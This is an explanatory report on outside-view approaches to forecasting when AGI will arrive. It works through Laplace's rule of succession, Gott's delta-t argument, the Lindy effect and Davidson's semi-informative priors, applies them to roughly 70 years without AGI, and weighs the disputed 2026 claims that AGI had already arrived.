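# Outside-view priors and reference classes for when AGI arrives

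## What is an outside-view forecast of AGI?

Researchers have been trying since the 1950s to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning computer systems that match people across the whole range of mental work rather than at one task such as chess or translation. Forecasts of its arrival differ by decades, partly because forecasters use different methods. A forecaster who takes the inside view works from a model of the technology, including what present systems lack, which steps remain, and how long each will take. A forecaster who takes the outside view sets those details aside and looks at how similar cases turned out, or how long people have already been trying.

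Definitions of AGI vary, so a forecast needs to specify one. From here on, this report uses the definition from *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, which Tom Davidson wrote in 2021 for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). It defines AGI as computer programs that can do "virtually any cognitive task as well as any human", for no more than it would cost to pay a person to do it. An accountancy firm with AGI could hand over its audits, client letters and hiring decisions, get work as good as its staff's, and pay no more than their wages. Davidson's definition allows for a collection of narrower programs that cover the tasks between them, and it leaves out bricklaying and other physical work.

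### The curriculum team

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky introduced the distinction between the two views, and the standard example is one of Kahneman's own projects. Kahneman recounts in *Beware the ‘inside view’* that in the 1970s he assembled a team to write a curriculum and textbook on judgment and decision making for Israeli high schools. After about a year of Friday meetings, the team had a detailed syllabus, a couple of chapters and a few trial lessons. Kahneman asked everyone to write down privately how long it would take to submit a finished draft, and the answers ranged from one and a half to two and a half years.

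One member, Seymour Fox, was an expert on curriculum development, and Kahneman asked him how other teams had fared from the same stage. Fox's own written estimate had been close to the others, but he answered that about 40% of such teams had never finished, and that he could think of none that finished in less than seven years or took more than ten. He rated Kahneman's team slightly below average. They carried on anyway, and the book took eight more years. By then the ministry had lost interest, and nobody ever used the book.

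Kahneman thinks the team extrapolated from the chapters it had already written, which were the easier ones, at a time when commitment was probably at its peak. It did not allow for the divorces, illnesses and bureaucratic problems that followed. Nobody could have predicted these particular events, but other teams had run into similar troubles, so the durations Fox remembered already included the resulting delays. Kahneman and Lovallo (1993), in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, generalised the point, arguing that people who take the inside view anchor their predictions on plans and scenarios and so tend to be too optimistic. That finding concerns people planning their own work, so it applies more clearly to an AI company's schedule than to an outsider's guess about the whole field.

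The teams Fox recalled form a reference class, the set of past cases that a forecaster treats as similar to the current one. For someone planning a new kitchen, it might be kitchen renovations in the same town. The base rate is how often, or how fast, the outcome occurred within that class. If seven in ten of those kitchens ran late, the base rate of delay is 70%. *The outside view*, an online textbook chapter, describes the simplest forecast of this kind as a model that returns its input unchanged, so the average duration of similar projects becomes the prediction.

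Kahneman treats that number as a starting point. If you know only that a woman lives in New York City, you should guess that her height is the average for women in the city. If you then learn that her son is the starting center of his high school basketball team, you should raise your guess. In probability, the belief you hold before seeing a piece of evidence is called the prior, and the belief you hold after seeing it is called the posterior.

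Fox made his forecast from memory, and Kahneman calls its accuracy a fluke that should not count as evidence for the method. He argues more generally that a properly chosen reference class will show roughly where the answer lies, but choosing that class is the hard part when forecasting AGI.

### Hazard rates and survival

Forecasts of arrival dates need two more terms. The hazard rate is the chance that an event happens in the next period, given that it has not happened yet, such as the chance that a ten-year-old refrigerator breaks down in its eleventh year. The survival function gives the share of cases still unresolved after a given time, such as the share of refrigerators still running after ten years. Each determines the other. If the hazard in year *i* is *h*ᵢ, the share surviving *t* years is

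S(t) = (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂) … (1 − hₜ).

Fox's figures show how the two behave. Take 100 curriculum teams, of which 40 never finish, and suppose that the other 60 finish in equal numbers during the eighth, ninth and tenth years. (Fox gave only the limits, so the even spread is an assumption.)

| Years elapsed | Teams still unfinished | Chance that an unfinished team finishes in the next year | Chance that it never finishes |
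|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 100 | 20% | 40% |
| 8 | 80 | 25% | 50% |
| 9 | 60 | 33% | 67% |
| 10 | 40 | 0% | 100% |

Up to the ninth year, success in the coming year becomes more likely with each year that passes without it, but so does permanent failure. After the tenth year, there is no chance of success. So we can't tell whether success is near just from how long a project has gone without it. That depends on how the hazard, the chance of success in a given year if it hasn't happened yet, changes over time, which Fox could learn from completed cases.

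### In isolation since 1956

Nobody can do the same for AGI, because the class of completed AGI projects is empty or has at most one disputed member. Davidson gets around this with a thought experiment. Suppose you went into isolation in 1956, the year of the Dartmouth meeting that most people treat as the start of the field of AI. Once a year you learn how many researcher-years and how much computation went into AI research, and that nobody has built AGI yet. You hear nothing about chess programs, neural networks or chatbots. What probability should you now give to AGI by some later year?

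The set-up excludes two things that most arguments about AGI depend on: what steps remain and how far along the field is. A long run of failures still carries some information. Suppose that in 1956 you thought it equally likely that the chance of success was 1% in each year or 5% in each year. By the end of 2020, there have been 64 years without success. A run that long had a probability of about 53% under the 1% hypothesis (0.99 multiplied by itself 64 times) and about 4% under the 5% hypothesis. The record therefore favours the lower figure by roughly 14 to 1, and your confidence in it should rise from 50% to about 93%. Your estimate for the coming year falls from 3% to about 1.3%. This example is much cruder than Davidson's model, which spreads belief over a continuous range of possible success rates, but the updating works in the same way.

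Reports on inputs also matter, because if twice as many people work on a problem this year as last, a forecaster may reasonably count this year as more than one attempt. Counting calendar years would then understate how fast the chances are accumulating.

Davidson presents his probabilities as reasonable degrees of belief, and does not claim that AI research has some objective chance of success each year, like a die. He calls the output a prior because a forecaster can go on to update it with evidence about the technology. Strictly, as he notes himself, it is already a posterior, since it counts the failure to build AGI by the end of 2020. (His central answer in 2021 was about 8% for AGI by the end of 2036.)

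### What counts as an outside view

People use the term "outside-view forecast" for at least three kinds of argument about AGI. Priors from elapsed effort are based on the years, researcher-years or computation already spent without producing AGI. Base rates from comparable projects are based on how often, and after how long, people developed other ambitious technologies, resolved mathematical conjectures or reached earlier goals of AI research. Long-run extrapolations extend trends that span centuries or far longer, such as the growth of the world economy or the timing of the steps by which intelligence evolved.

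Only the base rates from comparable projects closely resemble what Kahneman asked Fox for. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Inside vs. outside view* notes that people use "outside view" in several senses, and the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo proposed in 2021 to give up the term. Forecasters also combine these arguments. Davidson counts years of failed effort, but he also needs a starting estimate of how hard AGI is, which he takes partly from the record of other technologies.

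All outside-view forecasts of AGI condition on there being no AGI yet. Suppose a forecaster's original distribution put 30% on AGI arriving before the end of 2026, 14% on the ten years after that, and 56% on later or never. If 2026 ends without AGI, the forecaster drops the first 30% and rescales the remaining 70% to 100%, so the chance for the next ten years becomes 14/70, or 20%. The same step applies whether the distribution came from past years without AGI, from other projects or from an economic trend.

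### Is there still no AGI?

Until recently nobody had much reason to argue over this. In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters it was not unreasonable to feel that "we are now in the AGI era". A few days later Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wrote that "AGI has arrived", as Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) reported. When reporters asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, Brockman hedged, calling it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, took this remark as a sign that the word had become marketing. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently called AGI an irrelevant marketing term.

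On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous nineteenth-century conjecture about prime numbers. Two days later Elon Musk declared that superintelligence had arrived, though according to El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026) he neither named the model nor offered specific evidence. Alexandr Wang, who runs AI at Meta, described superintelligence as on its way, according to Imperatrice's *« La superintelligence est en train d’arriver »* (2026). Superintelligence normally means a system well beyond human ability, so anyone who accepts Musk's statement would ordinarily accept that AGI exists too.

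Many people in the field deny that Astra is AGI. The ARC Prize Foundation, whose ARC-AGI-3 puzzles Brockman had cited, said it was not claiming that Astra is AGI. Toby Walsh, of the University of New South Wales, told Information Age he was confident that Astra would fail at trivial things an eight-year-old can do. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, replied to Musk that this was a strange superintelligence, since no car can yet drive itself in all conditions and most 17-year-olds learn to drive in 20 hours. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) collected replies from some readers who objected that the 17-year-old had 17 years of training first and that driverless cars already carry paying passengers.

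Others place AGI in the near future. Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, expects it by 2028 or 2029, according to 24matins' *Demis Hassabis prévoit l’arrivée de l’AGI dès 2028* (2026). *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了* (程, 2026) reports that he had long said five to ten years, then three to five in early 2026. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who succeeded him as head of the laboratory in August, still described AGI as its guiding ambition in a 30 November interview, covered in Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief* (2026). On the same day, Altman and Brockman published a post on limits for superintelligence, which they described as still to be built, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). That conflicts with Musk's statement but not with Brockman's, since a company can believe that it has AGI and that superintelligence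 is still to come.

Much of this dispute is about what "AGI" means. OpenAI's charter defines it as systems that outperform humans at *most* economically valuable work, which is a lower bar than performing *virtually any* cognitive task. Hassabis wants a system that could derive Einstein's 1905 papers from the scientific knowledge available before 1901. That test arguably falls within Davidson's definition if "any human" includes Einstein. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (AGI Society, 2026) pointed out that neither Huang nor Brockman gave a definition, a test or a threshold.

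The claims do not meet Davidson's definition, which requires human-level performance on virtually all cognitive tasks. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, if it holds up, is a result on only one. Astra scored 97.6% on a set of very hard mathematics problems and 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of workplace automation, according to OpenAI's own figures, which the AGI Society lists. Without human scores for comparison, these results are not conclusive, but they hardly suggest uniform human-level performance. Driving counts against the claims to the extent that it is a cognitive task. LeCun's further complaint about robots matters less because the definition does not cover physical skill.

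Ethan Mollick, who is well disposed to the technology, tried Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 before its release. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, he asked whether it was as good as most human experts at most intellectual work that a person can do with a computer. He was very impressed but answered "almost", because the model fell well behind people in important parts of many tasks. This is one user's assessment from a handful of trials, but if it is right, Davidson's stricter standard has not been met either.

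It is therefore sensible to assume, as of early December 2026, that nobody has built AGI in Davidson's sense. The count of failed years since 1956 then rises from 64 at the end of 2020 to 70 at the end of 2026. This assumption is less secure than it was when Davidson wrote. Someone who gives a 10% chance to AGI already existing should apply an outside-view forecast only to the other 90%. If that forecast gives a 20% chance of arrival over the next ten years, the total chance that AGI exists by the end of them is 10% + (0.9 × 20%), or 28%.

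## What does Laplace's rule of succession say about AGI?

The rule of succession is one way to turn a run of failed years into a probability. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace used it to calculate the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow if you know nothing about the universe except that it has risen on each of the *N* days so far. The rule puts that chance at (*N* + 1)/(*N* + 2), which is 80% after three sunrises and approaches 100% as *N* grows, without ever reaching it. Using the share of past days on which the sun rose would give 100% after only three sunrises, which is too few to justify certainty.

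Every trial so far has failed to produce AGI, so the rule gives a small chance of success that shrinks with each new failure. Davidson begins his analysis with this calculation and then explains why he doesn't trust it.

### Deriving the rule

Laplace treated each day as a trial with a fixed but unknown chance of success, *p*. To express complete ignorance, he assumed that every value of *p* from 0 to 1 was equally likely. Under this uniform prior, *p* is as likely to lie between 0 and 0.01 as between 0.50 and 0.51.

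If you knew *p*, the chance of *n* failures in a row would be (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Since you don't, you average over all its possible values:

∫₀¹ (1 − p)ⁿ dp = 1/(n + 1)

Before any trial, then, the chance of one failure is 1/2, of two in a row 1/3, and of three in a row 1/4. To find the chance that the next trial fails after *n* failures, divide the chance of *n* + 1 failures in a row by the chance of *n*:

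[1/(n + 2)] ÷ [1/(n + 1)] = (n + 1)/(n + 2)

The chance that the next trial succeeds is therefore 1/(*n* + 2). By the same division, the chance that the next *m* trials all fail is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1).

An easier way to remember the result is to imagine two extra trials before the real ones, one success and one failure, and then take the share of successes among all the trials. After 64 real failures, that share is one success in 66 trials, or 1/66. Statisticians call the imaginary trials virtual observations.

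The estimate falls with every failure even though *p* itself never changes, because each failure shifts belief towards the lower values of *p*.

### From 64 failures to 70

Davidson counts each calendar year since 1956 as one trial, which makes 64 failures by the end of 2020. Laplace's rule then gives a 1/66, or 1.5%, chance of AGI in 2021. Over the 16 years to the end of 2036, the chance is 1 − 65/81, or about 20%.

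Redoing his 2021 calculation with 70 failures to the end of 2026 gives 1 − 71/81, or about 12%. Most of the drop comes from having ten years left instead of 16. With 64 failures and a ten-year window, the result would be 13%, so the six extra failures lower it by only about one percentage point. Keeping the 16-year window, which would now run to 2042, gives 18%.

The date by which AGI has a 50% chance of arriving also moves, from the end of 2085 on the 2020 count to the end of 2097 on the 2026 count. Six more years without AGI have therefore pushed it back by twelve years.

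### Too hopeful at the start

The first fault appears when *n* is zero. Before any research had taken place, the rule gave a 1/2 chance of AGI in the first year and a 91% chance (1 − 1/11) within the first ten. Ambitious research projects very rarely succeed that fast, and people knew this in 1956. Davidson has made the same point with the Gherkin, a London office tower finished in 2003, which under Laplace's rule had an even chance of collapsing in its first year.

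This early optimism still affects the forecast decades later. In Laplace's calculation, the failures so far are the only reason for doubt, but a forecaster in 1956 already had another reason, because hard projects usually take a long time. Lowering the starting chance to account for this also lowers the 20% for 2036.

Early forecasts also depend on the unit of time. The chance of AGI within the first decade is 83% if each trial lasts two years (five trials), but 99% if each lasts a month (120 trials). Nothing about AI research favours one unit over another, so the forecast shouldn't change with the unit. It does because the first trial always gets a 50% chance of success, however short it is.

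The choice of trial length matters much less now. From the end of 2020, the rule gives a 19.5% chance of AGI by 2036 with two-year trials, 19.8% with yearly trials and 20.0% with monthly trials. Davidson addresses the problem with a generalised rule with four inputs, in which the forecaster picks a lower starting chance to suit the trial length.

### Jeffreys and Haldane

The uniform prior is only one way to express ignorance about *p*. The Jeffreys prior puts more weight near 0 and 1, reflecting the view that many events are either almost certain to happen or almost certain not to. It amounts to half a virtual success and half a virtual failure, so real evidence outweighs it sooner than it outweighs the uniform prior. After *n* failures, the chance of success on the next trial is 0.5/(*n* + 1), roughly half of Laplace's figure when *n* is large. The Jeffreys prior gives about an 11% chance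 of AGI by 2036 on the 2020 count and about 6% on the 2026 count.

The Jeffreys prior also starts at 50%, so it still makes AGI in the early years too likely. It gives an 82% chance of AGI in the first ten years, which Davidson also considers unreasonably high.

The Haldane prior has no virtual observations, so the estimate is the share of real trials that succeeded. Three sunrises would therefore make the next one certain, which is the conclusion Laplace wanted to avoid. Likewise, 64 years without AGI would put the probability of AGI at zero, though a run of failures that long can't show that AGI is impossible.

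### A rule that does not depend on the unit

In *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, Sevilla and Erdil (2022) try to remove the rule's dependence on the unit of time. They imagine two seismologists whose region has had no earthquake for ten years. Both apply Laplace's rule correctly, but Ada treats the decade as one trial and gets a 2/3 chance of another decade without an earthquake, while Byron treats it as ten yearly trials and gets 11/21, or about 52%.

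The two disagree because they unknowingly started from different priors. Before they looked at the record, Ada's method gave a quiet decade a 1/2 chance, while Byron's gave it 1/11.

Sevilla and Erdil therefore replace separate trials with a continuous rate, λ, the average number of events per unit of time. They require the prior on λ to stay the same when the forecaster switches from years to months. Only a density proportional to 1/λ meets this condition. It gives equal weight to every tenfold range, so rates between once in 10 years and once in 100 years get as much weight as rates between once in 100 years and once in 1,000 years.

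Because there are infinitely many such ranges, the weights add up to infinity. Statisticians call a prior of this kind improper. It can still give sensible answers once enough evidence is in. If *S* events occurred in *T* years, the chance of none in the next *t* years is

(1 + t/T)^(−S)

AGI has not arrived yet, so *S* is zero. The formula then has the Haldane problem again, because it gives 1, meaning that AGI will never happen.

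Sevilla and Erdil offer two ways round it. One is to cut the *T* years into ever shorter trials, apply Laplace's ordinary rule, and see where the answer settles. The other uses a simplified form of Solomonoff induction, a method that gives more weight to hypotheses that a shorter computer program can express. Both lead to the same chance of no success in the next *t* years:

(1 + t/T)⁻¹ = T/(T + t)

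They don't apply this to AGI, but the calculation is simple. After 64 years without AGI, the chance of none in the next 16 is 64/80, which leaves a 20% chance of AGI by 2036. After 70 years without AGI, the chance of none in the next ten is 70/80, which leaves 12.5%.

| Prior | AGI in the first ten years of research | AGI by the end of 2036, after 64 failures | AGI by the end of 2036, after 70 failures |
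|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace | 91% | 19.8% | 12.3% |
| Jeffreys | 82% | 10.5% | 6.4% |
| Haldane | No usable answer | 0% | 0% |
| Sevilla and Erdil | No usable answer | 20.0% | 12.5% |

The new formula gives no usable estimate for the first decade because it requires some elapsed time, and its results are extreme when very little has passed. After one failed year, the chance of AGI within the next nine would have been 90%. After one failed month, the chance within the next ten years would have been 99%. Sevilla and Erdil say their rule keeps Laplace's virtual success and will be too aggressive when the record is still short and there is good reason to expect a long wait. In such cases they recommend using background information, as Davidson does.

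They consider the rule safe once the record is long enough to outweigh the prior. Whether 70 years is long enough depends on how hard AGI looked at the outset, because 70 years is long compared with an expected wait of five years but short compared with one of 300.

### The Pareto distribution

Benja Fallenstein and Alex Mennen had worked on the same problem in 2013, in a working paper for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit. They argued for a Pareto distribution, a curve with a long tail that people also use to describe incomes and city sizes, and Laplace's rule was one of their grounds for it. In its simplest form, with its shape parameter set to 1, the Pareto distribution gives the same *T*/(*T* + *t*) as Sevilla and Erdil's formula. (The astrophysicist Richard Gott reached that expression too, by a different argument.)

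According to MIRI's *New Paper*, they wanted to predict when people would have a clear idea of how much more progress AGI needs, rather than when AGI would arrive. They compared this point to a plane starting to taxi to the runway. Predicting it avoids a problem with the other calculations, which is that a forecaster may be sure AGI won't arrive next year and so reject any formula that gives it a 1.4% chance. The same forecaster may still be unsure whether next year will show how far off AGI is.

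Fallenstein and Mennen concluded that using a Pareto distribution, rather than a less skewed one with the same median, should shift attention towards short-term strategies, because the Pareto puts much of its probability early. After 70 years of waiting, the simplest version puts a quarter of the probability in the next 23 years and the second quarter in the 47 years after that.

Davidson objects that this curve gives too high a chance of success near the start. After one failed year, it gives the same chance of success in the next year as it gives for the next 30 years after 30 failed ones. He argues that the first chance should be much lower, because AGI looked hard before anyone tried to build it. He accepts the pattern as reasonable later on, once a project has taken far more effort than people first expected.

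### The case for keeping Laplace

Issa Rice defends the simple rule in Issawiki's *Laplace's rule of succession argument for AI timelines*. Rice says we should estimate how long a building will stand from what we know about other buildings. Someone who had never seen a building couldn't do that, and Laplace's rule would give them a wrong but reasonable answer, since every other method would also go wrong with so little data.

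This defence is weak because people in 1956 had relevant knowledge. They had never seen AGI, but they had seen plenty of research projects, and Davidson's thought experiment excludes only news about AI, not that knowledge. Rice's argument is stronger if no earlier project resembles AGI closely enough to be informative.

In a March 2021 comment on the forum post *Report on Semi-informative Priors for AI timelines (Open Philanthropy)*, the forecaster Nuño Sempere raised several other objections, including that a 50% chance in the first year might not have looked so absurd at the time. The organisers of the Dartmouth meeting had proposed a two-month study by ten people and expected a significant advance on one or more problems within the summer. Davidson replied that he wasn't sure they would have given AGI even odds within a year, and that they would have been wrong to do so. He granted that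 their optimism is some reason to raise the starting chance. But the advance they expected was far short of AGI.

Sempere also pointed out that the choice between daily and yearly trials hardly matters by now. Davidson agreed, but noted that it stops mattering only after Laplace's rule implies a very high chance that AGI would have arrived. With yearly trials, that chance was 64/65, or more than 98%, by the end of 2020.

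That poor record counts against the rule once a forecaster gives any weight to an alternative. Suppose you start with 20% on AGI being impossible and 80% on Laplace's rule. Sixty-four failures were certain if AGI is impossible, but had only a 1/65 chance under Laplace. Your confidence that AGI is impossible should rise to about 94%, and your chance of AGI by 2036 should fall to about 1%. (Davidson, who gave this example in his reply, put the figures at 92% and 1.6%.) If you replace Laplace with a rule that gives AGI a 1 in 100 chance on the first trial, your confidence in impossibility rises only to 29%, and the chance of AGI by 2036 is 6.3%. This forecast is higher because a rule with a lower starting chance makes 64 failures more likely, so they count less against it.

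Sempere's best objection is that Davidson may count the same failures twice. Davidson lowers the starting chance because AGI is a highly ambitious goal, but perhaps we know how ambitious it is only because decades of work have failed to reach it. Those failures would then lower the estimate once through the starting chance and again through the update. Davidson answered that AGI would have counted as highly ambitious even in 1956, since it would automate nearly all labour. But he accepted that knowing about the failures may have influenced the range of starting chances he favours, which would make the range too low.

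## Does a long wait so far mean a long wait to come?

Richard Gott arrived at the expression *T*/(*T* + *t*) without counting trials. In the summer of 1969 he visited the Berlin Wall, then eight years old, and wondered how long it would last. Gott (1997) recalls in *A grim reckoning* that he had no special knowledge of East-West relations, so he tried to estimate this from the Wall's age alone.

### The delta-t argument

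The Wall had a beginning and would have an end, and Gott's visit had to fall between the two. He was there on holiday and hadn't come to watch the Wall go up or come down, so nothing tied his visit to either date. He inferred that his visit was equally likely to fall at any point in the Wall's life.

That gave him a 50% chance of being there during the middle two quarters of the Wall's life. With a quarter of its life gone, the Wall's future would be three times as long as its past, and with three quarters gone, it would be a third as long. He told a friend there was a 50% chance the Wall would last between 2⅔ and 24 more years. It came down 20 years later, in November 1989.

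The general formula takes only a few steps. Let *r* be the share of the total life that has already passed. Gott's inference makes every value of *r* from 0 to 1 equally likely. The future is (1 − *r*)/*r* times as long as the past, and this ratio is at least *Y* whenever *r* is no more than 1/(1 + *Y*). So

P(remaining time ≥ Y × time so far) = 1/(1 + Y)

Gott called this the delta-t argument and published it in *Nature* as *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects* (1993). The Copernican principle is the assumption that an observer's position is unlikely to be special. In the paper, he switched to a 95% range, which runs from 1/39 of the time so far to 39 times it.

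### Seventy years without AGI

To apply the formula to AGI, we treat the absence of AGI as the thing that has lasted. By the end of 2026, that absence will have lasted 70 years.

| | Further years without AGI | Date AGI arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 70 | 2096 |
| 50% range | 23 to 210 | 2050 to 2236 |
| 95% range | 1.8 to 2,730 | 2028 to 4756 |

Gott's formula gives a 12.5% chance of AGI within ten years, the same as Sevilla and Erdil's rule, because substituting *Y* times *T* for *t* turns their formula into Gott's.

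Gott applied his formula to a wait of this kind in October 1999, after a reporter asked him when the Dow Jones share index would next have a record one-day fall. The last record was 723 days old, and he gave a 95% chance that, between November 1999 and the end of 2076, either the record would be broken or people would stop recording the index. A bigger fall came in April 2000. The wait for AGI could also end without AGI, because people could give up on AI research or die out. The formula's 12.5% covers every way the wait could end, so the chance of AGI itself should be somewhat lower.

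The formula's 95% ranges have usually been correct. Gott (2007), in *Longevity of the Human Spaceflight Program*, reports that 40 of the 44 New York shows running on the day his *Nature* paper appeared had since closed, all within the predicted range. The range also held for 295 of the 312 world leaders whose cases he could settle. But the ranges are extremely wide. The musical *Cats*, which had already run for 3,885 days, was predicted to run for another 100 days to 415 years. A forecast that AGI will arrive between 2028 and 4756 will probably be correct too, but it is too wide to be of much use for planning.

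### The Lindy effect

The Lindy effect is the tendency of things that have lasted longer to have longer left. The mathematician Benoît Mandelbrot named it after an anecdote about Lindy's deli and the careers of comedians. Books are a common example, since you would expect one that has been in print for 300 years to outlast one that has been in print for three.

Ord (2023) shows in *The Lindy Effect* that a long wait so far can mean a long wait to come even if the hazard is constant, as long as you don't know how large it is. A hazard that falls with age, because whatever survives gets tougher, would also explain the pattern. But for AGI that would mean the problem gets harder every year, which seems wrong when computers and methods keep improving.

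Suppose the yearly hazard is equally likely to be anything from 0 to some maximum *K*. For any one hazard *k*, the chance of surviving *t* years is e^(−kt). The average over all the possible values is

S(t) = (1 − e^(−Kt))/(Kt)

After enough time the exponential term all but vanishes and leaves 1/(*Kt*), which halves every time *t* doubles. That is Gott's formula again.

Ord doesn't apply this to AGI, but if *K* is 10% a year, your expected hazard starts at 5% a year. After 70 years without AGI it falls to about 1.4%, and the chance of another 70 years without AGI is almost exactly half. As with Laplace's rule, your estimate has changed even though AGI has not become harder to build.

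Ord finds that a longer wait so far still implies a longer wait to come if the hazard rises steadily. If the hazard grows in proportion to the time elapsed, at an unknown rate, the median remaining wait after 70 years is 29 years instead of 70. The effect disappears if the hazard grows exponentially.

It also fades if you can rule out very low hazards. If you are sure that the yearly hazard is constant, at least 1% and still at most 10%, the median remaining wait after 70 years without AGI is about 32 years. That median can never rise above 69 years, however long AGI fails to appear. So a median of 70 more years depends on taking seriously the possibility that AGI is extremely hard.

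### Six old dogs

In *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* (2000), the physicist Carlton Caves objects that Gott's formula ignores almost everything a forecaster knows. He imagines learning that a stranger is celebrating her 50th birthday. Gott's formula gives her a one in two chance of living past 100 and a one in three chance of living past 150. Both chances are far too high, given what everybody knows about how long people live.

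Caves collected the ages of 24 dogs belonging to people in his department and offered Gott a bet on each of the six that were over ten years old. Caves would stake $1,000 per dog, at two to one in Gott's favour, that it would not live to twice its age. Under Gott's formula each dog had an even chance of living that long, so the six bets together gave Gott an expected profit of $3,000. Gott declined. Caves (2008), in *Predicting future duration from present age*, reports that all six dogs had since died and that he would have won every bet.

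Gott replies that the oldest dogs in a group are special by definition, and that the formula should work for a dog picked at random or for all 24 together. He is right, but this doesn't help much with individual forecasts, which can still be badly wrong. Ord shows that, for any population, guessing a future as long as the past will be too high half the time and too low half the time, provided you spread the guesses evenly across everyone's life. For people, the guess is far too low for children and far too high for pensioners. Gott's tests come out well because these errors balance.

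The deeper problem, according to Caves, is that Gott knew how old the Wall was. A visitor who didn't know could reasonably think it equally likely to be in the first or second half of its life. Once he learns that it is eight years old, he should take his earlier beliefs about how long such a wall would last, strike out every lifetime under eight years, and rescale the rest. If *S* is the survival function he started with and *t* is the present age, then

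P(remaining time ≥ Y × t) = S((1 + Y)t)/S(t)

This equals 1/(1 + *Y*) for all ages only if *S* is proportional to 1/*t*, which means we know of no time scale for the thing in question. Caves accepts Gott's formula as the best choice in that situation, which he thinks is rare.

Caves's baseball example is closer to AGI, since it also involves waiting for something to happen. In 1996 the Chicago White Sox had not won the World Series since 1917, and Gott's formula gave them a 10% chance of winning by 2005. If each of the 30 major-league clubs had an equal chance every year, the figure would have been 26%. The White Sox won in 2005. The Chicago Cubs had not won since 1908, and in 2008 the formula gave a 50% chance that they would go at least 99 more years without a title, compared with 3.5% if all clubs had equal chances. Caves points out that players, managers and owners all turn over in much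 less than a century, so a century of failure is weak evidence about the current team.

The staff, computers and favoured methods of AI research have all changed since 1956 too, which is a reason to doubt that we can learn much about the 2030s from failures in the 1960s. But the comparison is limited. We know how hard it is to win the World Series because somebody does it nearly every year, and we have no such information about AGI.

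Gott's better defence is that he uses a scale-free prior because he doesn't know the scale, without claiming that there isn't one. This defence works better for AGI than for dogs. But like Laplace's rule, the prior leaves out what people already knew in 1956 about ambitious research.

### Sampling researchers

The estimate also depends on what you are a random sample of. Gott's argument assumes you are equally likely to be in any year of the wait. In 2015, the futurist Alexey Turchin proposed picking a random AI researcher instead. Because the field has grown, most researchers have worked in recent years, so a random one probably works close to the end of the wait in calendar time.

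Turchin estimated from publication counts that AI research doubles every five to ten years. Under steady exponential growth, each doubling period contains about as much research as all the years before it. A random researcher has a 50% chance of belonging to the first half of all the research that will precede AGI, so the median arrival is one doubling away. Using the five-year figure, Turchin calculated a 50% chance of AGI by 2020 and near certainty before 2035.

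The first date passed without AGI, which is only weak evidence against a forecast of 50%. Repeating the calculation at the end of 2026 gives a 50% chance by the end of 2031 and 75% by the end of 2036, compared with 12.5% by 2036 when you sample years. With a ten-year doubling time, the chance by 2036 is 50%.

In this forecast, the median stays one doubling away however many doublings pass without success, because each doubling brings as much new effort as all the effort before it. This is Ord's exponential case, in which the Lindy effect disappears. But if the number of researchers stops growing, matching all past effort takes longer and the median moves later.

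Both ways of sampling are hard to justify. Nobody drew you at random from the years since 1956. You are reading about AGI partly because so many people now work on it, which is some reason to give busy years more weight. But most readers are not AI researchers, and Turchin admitted that he wasn't one either. Caves's objection also applies to both versions, since we know the date and roughly how much research has been done. The remaining disagreement is about whether the chance of success builds up with time or with work. Work seems more plausible, though a researcher-year today may not be worth the same as one in 1960.

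### The same rule applied to progress

Scott Alexander (2026), in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, applies Gott's reasoning to the recent run of progress in AI. Some people dismiss forecasts of powerful AI because every exponential trend eventually flattens into an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid. Alexander agrees that AI progress must flatten, but asks why it should do so now. Official forecasters repeatedly expected growth in solar power to level off, but it continued. In early 2026 a Wharton team predicted that progress in the AI capabilities measured by the research organisation METR would slow, which Alexander ranks as the worst such mistake.

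Alexander thinks the best way to predict a trend is to understand what drives it. For those who don't trust any model of AI progress, he suggests the Lindy effect as a default. Most people date the era of scaling, in which developers improve AI by training larger models on more data and computation, from 2019. After seven years, the median estimate under the Lindy effect is that the trend will last seven more, and the chance that it ends within two years is 1 − 7/9, or 22%. The 22% figure assumes a Pareto distribution, and Alexander says he is unsure what that would mean for AI.

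The same rule suggests a long wait when you apply it to the absence of AGI and continued rapid progress when you apply it to the scaling trend. In both cases it predicts that whatever has been going on will continue, and the forecaster decides what that is. The rule gives an even chance that scaling continues past 2033 and a 9% chance of AGI by then. Both estimates could be right if seven more years of progress still fall short of AGI, but that depends on how far away AGI is, and neither calculation uses any information about that.

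The two uses do clash. In *Against the Copernicans* (2007), the philosopher Brian Weatherson imagines two plays, one of which opened before the other. They have been running together for exactly as long as the newer play has been running. Gott's formula therefore gives the same probability to "both plays will still be running" as to "the newer play will still be running". This implies that if the newer play is still running, the older one is certain to be running too.

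The same reasoning can be applied with the absence of AGI as the older play and the scaling trend as the newer one. AGI has been absent for 70 years and the trend has lasted for seven, so the two have overlapped for seven. The formula then implies that AGI is certain not to arrive while the trend continues. This is absurd, because continued progress should make AGI more likely. Some of Weatherson's readers answered that you can't treat the present as a random moment in all three periods at once. They may be right, but a forecaster then has to choose one of the periods, and Gott's argument includes no rule for choosing.

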